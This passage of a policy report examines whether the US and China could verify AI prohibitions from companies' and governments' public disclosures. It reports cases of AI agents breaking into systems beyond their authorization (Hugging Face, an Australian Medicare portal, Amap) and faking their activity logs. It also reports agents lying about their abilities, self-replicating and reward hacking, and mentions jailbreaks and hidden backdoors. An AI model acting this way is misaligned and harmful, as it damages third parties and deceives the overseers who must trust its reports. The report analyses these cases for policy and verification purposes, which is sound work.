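The AI Incident Database dates the Hugging Face attack to July 11. Hugging Face disclosed it five days later without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI confirmed its role to Hugging Face about ten days after the attack.

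Accounts differ on how quickly OpenAI noticed. In its statement, OpenAI said its security team discovered the activity internally, but not when. People familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI's statement gives no date for the discovery.

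The victim of the Medicare breach did not notice it. OpenAI found the breach during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12. On September 10, 84 days after the breach, it emailed an address that the Australian agency uses for security tips from the public. Staff found the message the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it on September 19.

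OpenAI attributed the delay after its discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

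Australian officials were also reluctant to publicize the breach. On September 18 the agency's head of information security wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about it without mutual consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach the following week, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A foreign analyst relying on public information would not have known about the breach for about 14 weeks.

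### Would SB 53 have required a report?

A deputy director at OES told a California hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) reached a similar but more tentative conclusion in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The harm was too limited for the other categories, so only deception of the developer could apply. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but they didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests of deception arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company. A materially increased risk of catastrophe was the hardest point to establish, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

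After Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, independent investigators found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception. The increase in catastrophic risk is still doubtful, although someone could argue that agents able to organize such an attack make a catastrophe more likely.

The Medicare breach fits the definition less well. Nobody was hurt, and the published accounts don't suggest that the agent deceived OpenAI. If the law had required a report, OpenAI would have had to file one by about August 27, two weeks before it emailed Australia. But California receives these reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so Australia would have had no right to see the report.

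Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents that did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Arnold and Llerena would lower the threshold so that companies had to report losing control of a model or having its weights stolen, even when no harm resulted. They also want governments to share information with close allies, which would have helped Australia but would do little for China.

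### What the voluntary accounts show

The companies' voluntary accounts gave outsiders far more information than SB 53 would have. On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The first voluntary accounts differed more in how much they disclosed. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the victim's detailed report with the short update OpenAI published in late July. At that stage, an analyst trying to find out what had happened would have learned more from the victim's report.

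The independent analysis also had limits that OpenAI requested. It covered July 7 to 13 according to Fortune, or June 26 to July 13 according to Mission Local. Both periods began well after May, when OpenAI first detected irregular activity. METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company investigated the incident. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew, which a verifier would need to establish to judge whether the company had knowingly broken the ban.

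The nonprofit laboratory Transluce identified several other incidents, which OpenAI had not disclosed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*. In May, agents tried to get into a digital library at the University of New Mexico and the public data platform Data USA, apparently without success. These attempts would not break a ban on entering other people's computers, but a stricter rule could prohibit trying.

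By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving misaligned agents. It was also reviewing agent tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The analyst in Beijing could easily show that American systems had broken the behavior ban, but she could not tell how often, because some notifications might not have involved a successful break-in and the review was still under way.

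### Looking for Chinese incidents

A search for Chinese equivalents turns up very little. Baptista and Chen examined more than 200 documents and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the Chinese industry for *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters investigation published on September 29. They found at least 20 studies or evaluations in which agents using Chinese models had deceived people, replicated themselves or tested boundaries. In one simulation, agents lied about their abilities to win a business contract. But Baptista and Chen found no evidence that such agents had escaped to the wider internet on their own or evaded shutdown.

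A milder incident was already under way when the investigation appeared. Between September 28 and October 8, agents kept trying to get information from Alibaba's map service, Amap, after it blocked their routine requests. The research group Swarmchasers recorded 2,818 attempts and linked the agents to Tencent's cloud infrastructure.

Two days after Swarmchasers published its findings, Tencent acknowledged that agents it used to evaluate other companies' models had behaved in ways it had not intended. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* describes this as apparently the first such admission by a major Chinese company. Most of the agents' attempts failed, and Swarmchasers found no evidence that the agents had breached Amap's main safeguards. The ban would need a fairly broad definition of unauthorized entry to cover the few attempts that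 returned information.

The lack of a more serious known Chinese case is weak evidence that none has occurred. China's reporting rules require incident reports to the authorities but not public disclosure. Baptista and Chen note that Chinese companies have faced less public scrutiny and fewer calls from whistleblowing employees. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told them that incidents in China "might not be publicly reported".

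A foreign victim might disclose an attack but not know who was responsible. Hugging Face detected the intruders but couldn't identify them until OpenAI came forward. If a Chinese developer's agents had carried out the attack and the developer had kept quiet, the public record might contain only an attack by unknown agents. Outsiders can sometimes trace activity without an admission, as Swarmchasers did when it traced the Amap requests to a cloud provider.

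The value of silence as evidence depends on how often incidents become public. Suppose the American analyst initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a Chinese agent seriously broke the ban in 2026. If such a violation would become public 80 percent of the time, hearing nothing should lower her estimate to about 17 percent. If it would become public only 20 percent of the time, her estimate should fall only to about 44 percent. The reporting rate for incidents inside China is unknown, but it is probably closer to 20 percent than to 80 percent.

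Serious incidents may also be rarer in China. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, suggested in September that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they encountered such incidents. This is plausible, since GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading American models in tests of complex cyberattacks. The analyst could reasonably start with a lower estimate for China because of what she knew about Chinese models' abilities, but the lack of reports would still add little.

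### AI companions for minors

China already has a version of the third ban. Rules that the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026 took effect on July 15. They prohibit companies from offering minors virtual partners, virtual family members or other virtual intimate relationships, according to AI Safety in China. The rules apply only to services that provide continuous emotional interaction and exclude tools such as tutoring bots. Companies must also offer modes for different age groups and get parental consent for users under 14.

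The American analyst could use the CAC's lists to check compliance. She would look for companion apps, match each one to its entry using the number the app must display, and sign up as a 15-year-old to see whether the app offered a virtual partner. The listing would identify the organization to ask about a violation, but it would not show that the app obeyed the rule.

She could also test a random sample from the lists. If she tested 60 companion apps and none offered a virtual partner to a minor, she could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the listed companion apps did. She would first have to work out which listed apps were companions, because the lists give names but not intended ages. Her testers might need Chinese phone numbers, and her results would not cover unlisted apps or teenagers who lied about their age.

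The analyst in Beijing has no comparable list of American services. GPT-6 Astra's system card reports how the model treats teenage users, but not what other companies build with it. SB 53 covers the largest models, but a companion can run on a much smaller one. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, doesn't create a public registry like the CAC's. The analyst could find popular apps in an app store and test them, and would probably learn more from American journalists and lawsuits than from the official disclosures.

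A broader ban would be harder to check in either country. The Global Call's example for children includes "hidden or manipulative interactions with minors". A tester can see within minutes whether an app offers a virtual girlfriend, but might need weeks of conversation to tell whether it manipulates its users. Two governments could also disagree about what counts as manipulation.

### AI and nuclear launch

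In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Global Call cites this as a precedent for further agreements. The ban on AI control of that decision is the only one of the four on which the two governments have publicly taken the same position, but neither country's disclosures help to verify it.

SB 53, CAISI's tests and China's generative AI filings largely leave out military systems. A launch system also doesn't need a frontier model, since a fairly simple program could send the order. Even full access to every commercial laboratory in both countries would therefore not show whether either country was following the prohibition.

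US federal agencies must publish annual inventories of their AI use cases under a 2020 executive order and later guidance from the White House budget office. These inventories describe each system's purpose and can show, for example, that an immigration agency uses facial recognition. They would help a verifier if a treaty restricted how civilian agencies use AI. China does not seem to publish an equivalent.

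However, the guidance exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from publishing individual use cases, and it doesn't apply to national security systems elsewhere in the government. The Energy Department, which makes the country's nuclear warheads, publishes an inventory, but its classified work would not appear in it. An analyst who searched every inventory and found no AI in the launch system would learn nothing about whether the military had installed it, because the inventories would look the same either way.

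The promise is also hard to define. Suppose software recommends a strike and a human officer has two minutes to approve it. The officer makes the decision, but with so little time might almost always follow the recommendation. The Global Call's version would also prohibit handing over "critical command-and-control decisions", which would cover more of the process but leave more room to argue about which decisions are critical.

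Both governments may keep this promise anyway out of self-interest, since neither would want a software error to start a nuclear war. But their disclosures would provide no warning if one of them changed its mind.

### The instruments compared

The table scores how useful each instrument is to a foreign analyst, with one point for each of the six tests on which it does reasonably well. An instrument gets zero if its public information is irrelevant to the ban, because precision or speed would not help. The scores are rough judgments. SB 53 gets a point for cost of falsehood even though its fines are small for a large company. The Chinese lists get a point for timeliness because the CAC updates them every month or two, which is fast enough for a ban on companion apps.

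| Instrument | Biological weapons | Break-ins | Companions for minors | Nuclear launch | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US system cards (mostly voluntary) | 2: relevance, precision | 2: relevance, precision | 0 | 0 | They mostly cover released models, and outsiders can't repeat the main tests |
| US developers' incident reports (voluntary) | 0 | 3: relevance, precision, checkability | 0 | 0 | Victims can compare them with their own records, but companies choose what to publish and when |
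| SB 53's public documents (law) | 2: relevance, cost of falsehood | 0 | 0 | 0 | Summaries are enough to comply, and incident reports are confidential |
| US federal testing (voluntary) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The government publishes almost no results for American models |
| US federal use-case inventories (law) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | They list civilian agencies' uses and exempt the military |
| Chinese registry and filings (law) | 0 | 0 | 4: relevance, coverage, checkability, timeliness | 0 | They identify services that outsiders can try, but include no test results |
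| Chinese security assessments (law) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Results are confidential, and the standard requires no tests for weapons or break-ins |
| Chinese model cards and open weights (voluntary) | 3: relevance, precision, checkability | 2: relevance, checkability | 0 | 0 | Outsiders can test published models themselves, but not private ones |
| Chinese developers' incident statements (voluntary) | 0 | 2: relevance, checkability | 0 | 0 | Tencent's is apparently the first from a major company, and it followed an outside report |

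## Can a rival state believe and use what the other side discloses?

US government testers have already done much of what the imagined analyst in Washington would do. Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published at least five evaluations of Chinese models, the last jointly with the UK AI Security Institute. Chinese institutes can't test the leading American models as thoroughly, because the developers keep the weights secret and restrict Chinese users.

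### What American testers found in Chinese models

| Published | Model | One of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | With a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safeguards), R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models |
| December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | It was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
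| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | It was about eight months behind the leading US models |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Its overall abilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | It completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts |

When a developer publishes a model's weights, CAISI can test the model without the developer's permission. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers. They never sent a question to Z.ai's service, so Z.ai couldn't recognize them and change the answers. They also reproduced Z.ai's scores on two public benchmarks, which suggests that Z.ai had reported those scores honestly. Z.ai had published nothing about GLM-5.2's results on cyberattacks or safeguards, so CAISI had no claims to check on those subjects.

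The testers still relied on Z.ai for some information. They used a prompt that Z.ai had published when they ran the math benchmarks, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. A foreign laboratory that didn't know the best settings could underestimate a model's abilities.

Kimi K3 was harder to test. Moonshot released it on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, before the weights were public. Because of the model's hosting setup, the testers ran only some of their cyber tests and had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. UK AISI said it planned to test Kimi K3 again after the weights were released, on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

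Independent testing made the most difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores, but found the model level with GPT-5, which was eight months old, on its own set of tests. V4 Pro scored 90 percent to OpenAI's GPT-5.5's 96 on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, but only 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language.

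DeepSeek may have reported every number truthfully and still given a flattering impression by choosing favorable tests. CAISI says it committed to its tests in advance, which would prevent it from choosing them to suit the results. But Chinese engineers can't check the PortBench scores, because CAISI hasn't published the test.

To combine its tests, CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability p that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

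p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fits these values to all the results and converts them to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. The method assumes a single number can describe a model's ability, which is reasonable for a ranking. But a capability ban usually concerns one particular ability, and a model that is eight months behind overall could be much closer in biology.

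Even the same test can give different scores for the same model. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws that OpenAI also used for Astra. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3 about two weeks later, GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on it. The testers may have changed a setting, and the gap hardly matters when comparing models. But if a treaty had set the limit at 22 percent, GLM-5.2 would have been under it in one report and over it in the other.

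CAISI's published tests would also do little to verify a ban on AI help with biological weapons. Its biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how often and in how much detail the model answered sensitive questions, but didn't check whether the answers were correct, and the testers left the model's trained refusals in place. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of the questions than other Chinese models but far more than the American ones. These results are useful evidence of how the model behaves, but not of what it is capable of. If CAISI ran a fuller test with the refusals removed, it would probably keep the results secret.

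Beijing can learn something about American models from the same reports, because CAISI includes American scores for comparison. For example, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent on ExploitBench with some of its safeguards switched off. The administration's instruction in June to stop publishing model reviews apparently didn't cover Chinese models, since CAISI published its work on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July.

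### Why Chinese testers can't do the same

A Chinese laboratory that wants to test a leading American model must ask the developer for access or buy it as a customer. In September 2025 Anthropic restricted purchases further by extending its ban on customers in China to companies elsewhere that are more than half Chinese-owned.

A Chinese think tank also asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused. Anthropic gave selected organizations early access in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the project grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries but included no Chinese institutions.

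The US government added its own restrictions on June 12 with an export control order that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By mid-July it had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved US users. A ban on all foreign nationals excludes British testers as well as Chinese ones, unless officials make an exception.

American officials also worry that developers can copy a model's abilities from its answers. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. On September 8, the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced US models in this way, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Testers and distillers both send a model many questions and save the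 answers, so a developer can't easily give testers access while blocking distillers.

Chinese developers publish comparisons with American models, as Z.ai did in its model card for GLM-5.3. But at best they can test the versions on sale, while CAISI gets versions with fewer safeguards.

### Complaints from Beijing and Washington

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives a Chinese view of these restrictions. Dong argues that American institutions wrote most of the standards used to judge a model like Mythos, and wrote them for American products. When someone declares such a model safe to release, outsiders can't tell whether the developer did the assessment alone. Access then depends more on a country's political alignment than on its safety record. Dong accepts that the risks are real, but thinks terms such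 as "frontier threshold" have also become tools for protecting American companies.

American officials have given her some reason for suspicion. When CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that American AI dominates. The president's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Some of the tests have little to do with safety, such as one that found Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

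CAISI's technical findings don't always favor American companies. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 probably resisted hijacking better than other open models. Chinese engineers have the weights of both models, so they can repeat the public tests on them. They can't do this for the American models in the comparison, which supports Dong's complaint about closed models.

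Chinese state media prefer to measure the gap in performance. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. CAISI's figure of eight months measures time, so the two don't necessarily conflict. On a test where the best models all score above 90 percent, several months of progress may raise scores by only a few points.

American complaints are partly about how little Chinese developers publish. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. Only nine releases had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it applied to the specific model released, so a company that tested its main model and released ten smaller versions would look worse than one that released fewer versions.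 The firm also cautions that developers may have run tests without publishing the results.

Other Americans doubt that testing is enough. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report in November that compares Chinese models with equipment from Huawei, which American carriers kept buying after Congress warned against it. The investigators found that Chinese models can differ in behavior and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. For example, testers who had a model's weights could still miss a backdoor if they didn't know what triggered it. A Chinese laboratory would face the same problem if it obtained an American model.

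The House report also has a classified annex. Z.ai and the Chinese government can't respond to evidence they haven't seen, just as the US government can't assess a security filing that the CAC keeps confidential.

### Access that reassures can also expose secrets

Anthropic could have refused the Chinese think tank even if it had nothing to hide. The scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a crisis or a war. Agreement is possible only if the access one side needs for reassurance is access the other can safely allow. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) extends this argument to AI.

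The access needed to check a disclosure depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missiles in silos with biological weapons. A silo is large, stays in one place and looks unlike civilian buildings, so satellites can do much of the checking. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and an inspector who enters the plant to find out which may also see valuable commercial processes.

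Daley places AI data centers between the two. Their size and heavy power use help outsiders find them, but one center may run commercial products, permitted research and military programs. An inspector checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power in a war.

Testing a model involves the same trade-off. If Anthropic let Chinese experts run Mythos without safeguards, the experts could judge its abilities, but they would also have a very good tool for finding flaws in American software. Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2's weights, so CAISI's tests exposed little that wasn't already available. But a government that considers a model militarily important is unlikely to let its developer publish the weights.

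Daley's own argument is that attempts to solve the problem can make it worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. One side fears that its records will reveal too much, so it shares less. The other side is then less certain about compliance and asks for more access. Better software for analyzing the records makes cheating easier to detect, but it also lets the inspecting state infer more secrets from the same data, including data it stored years earlier. The inspected state may respond by sharing even less.

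Domestic politics can add to the pressure. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and measurement could not determine how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to cite every conceivable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible.

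Daley's remedy is what he calls filterability, meaning a monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the inspected state check what it revealed. Dong is more optimistic about the technology. She writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Daley agrees that such proofs can work under stated assumptions, but considers it unproven that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. Both expect political arguments over where to set red lines to continue.

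Daley's argument applies only if both countries want some restraint. If one country expected a short lead in AI to become permanent, it would have little reason to accept monitoring, however well the filter worked.

### What makes a foreign disclosure credible

The threat of legal punishment for false disclosures gives a rival state limited reassurance. Under SB 53, Beijing would have to trust California's attorney general to pursue a company that made a false statement. Z.ai has been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026, so it could face legal action for misleading investors. But Washington might doubt that Hong Kong officials would pursue a case that Beijing wanted dropped.

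Admissions are more convincing, because a company gains little from reporting problems with its own models. Chinese developers make some in their technical papers. Colville found descriptions of agents exploiting network access that their test environments allowed, and in some cases crashing the company's own infrastructure. In June, Alibaba's Qwen team wrote that reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, is an inevitable result of sustained training toward an imperfect goal. The papers contain no case of an agent escaping a properly secured environment or harming someone else's systems, but a developer would have more reason to leave that out.

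A rival should be more careful with a claim that a model is powerful, such as an announcement that it can break into almost anything, than with an admission that a safeguard failed. A government that wants to deter an attack may be happy for rivals to think its AI is dangerous.

Repeating a test independently is the check that depends least on anyone's motives. CAISI's results agreed with Z.ai's benchmark scores, which is persuasive because the two organizations had no common interest in the result. Tests by a third country can add further evidence, although Beijing may see Britain as too close to Washington. Dong suggests involving researchers from Europe and Singapore, and Singapore might be easier for both sides to accept.

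Even credible evidence may not change policy. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, none had a clear answer. Qian considers the problem largely psychological, with anxious people noticing the evidence that confirms their fears.

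Another benchmark probably won't satisfy someone who can't say what would. But some doubt is reasonable, because CAISI's published evaluations cover only models that Chinese companies have released. An American official who fears a secret military model can accept every score and remain just as worried.

### When the government directs the company

CAISI's publishing pause and the removal of Z.ai's list of software flaws suggest that both governments can influence what companies and testers disclose. The White House also pushed out CAISI's new leader, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, according to the Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

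American companies probably have more freedom to disagree with their government in public. Anthropic has had a long quarrel with the Department of War, and outsiders learned of the June export order quickly because Anthropic's models disappeared from sale. A Chinese company under similar pressure would be less likely to say so. The House investigators argue that the Chinese state backs open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them. One annex of their report concerns Zhipu, now Z.ai, and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force.

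But American openness about commercial disputes doesn't extend to classified contracts. Beijing can use American disclosures to catch a company acting without its government's approval, though it can't rely on them to reveal a violation Washington ordered. Chinese disclosures have the same weakness for Washington.

### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The two governments have been trying to discuss these risks directly.

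| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | First government talks on AI, with no lasting process |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to hold a government dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | According to Washington, agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

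MacCarthy and Schonander say the Geneva talks failed because the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. The Asia Society's analysts think neither delegation represented an institution with both the expertise to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has most of the US government's expertise in testing models, but it can't control their release, and its critical reports on Chinese companies make it an awkward partner for Beijing. China has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risks.

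On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help each country understand the other's test reports, but a government can explain how it tests models without revealing what it found.

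The two sides described the Shenzhen meeting differently. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Both accounts may be accurate, but Bessent's describes a specific commitment and Xinhua's only a general aim. Without an agreed text, a verifier wouldn't know which military actions count as major.

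The incident channel was also unfinished. On the day of the meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the channel's details were due within days, but apparently neither government had published them by early December. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two leaders expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). That position leaves room for exchanging information but makes a binding ban unlikely for now.

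### Making the two countries' records comparable

An incident channel will work only if each government hears about incidents at home. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need to make major AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He suggests one trigger could be an AI agent getting into websites in either country without authorization. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

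The choice of trigger would make a large difference. Suppose an American company's agent entered a Chinese hospital's booking system, read some records and damaged nothing, much as OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal. Washington would have to notify Beijing under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's. Washington might not even know about the break-in, because SB 53 probably wouldn't require the company to report it. The new federal task force has, however, told developers to report incidents. If a Chinese company's agent entered an American hospital's system, China's rules might bring a serious incident to the Chinese authorities' attention, but the two countries haven't agreed on what counts as "serious".

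A common incident form could build on California's, but it should also include exact times and network addresses so that the victim could search its own logs. A vague warning might not have helped Australian officials find the Medicare breach. Times and addresses would reveal very little about how the model works, so in Coe and Vaynman's terms, disclosing them would do fairly little harm to the discloser's security.

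Test reports would need common fields too:

- the exact version of the model;
- which safeguards were switched on;
- how many attempts and how much computing the testers allowed;
- who graded the answers.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 contains most of this. A Chinese security assessment instead records mainly how often a chatbot gives acceptable answers, so the two governments would first have to agree on which dangers to test for. The Asia Society's analysts think chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons might be the easiest place to start, because neither government wants other countries or groups to acquire them. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for such risks since April 2024, but in a Top Secret environment, so it could probably share only its general methods.

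Agreeing on shared terms may also take work. The White House said in September the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua was still writing about AI in November. The choice of term could affect what an agreement covers, because many dangerous systems are far from superintelligent. Negotiators would also have to specify whether *anquan* meant safety, security or both.

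MacCarthy and Schonander want the two countries to exchange testing protocols in parallel, with neither making its own safety work conditional on the other's. This could begin without a treaty, but either side could then stop or hold something back without breaking a promise. Daley favors joint technical exercises before negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that were later used in the nuclear test ban treaty's verification system, but Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises.

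An open model would suit a first exercise. CAISI and a Chinese institute could each run the same public test on GLM-5.2 and compare their scores. Neither would have to reveal secrets, and both would learn how much their measurements differed before a treaty depended on such measurements.
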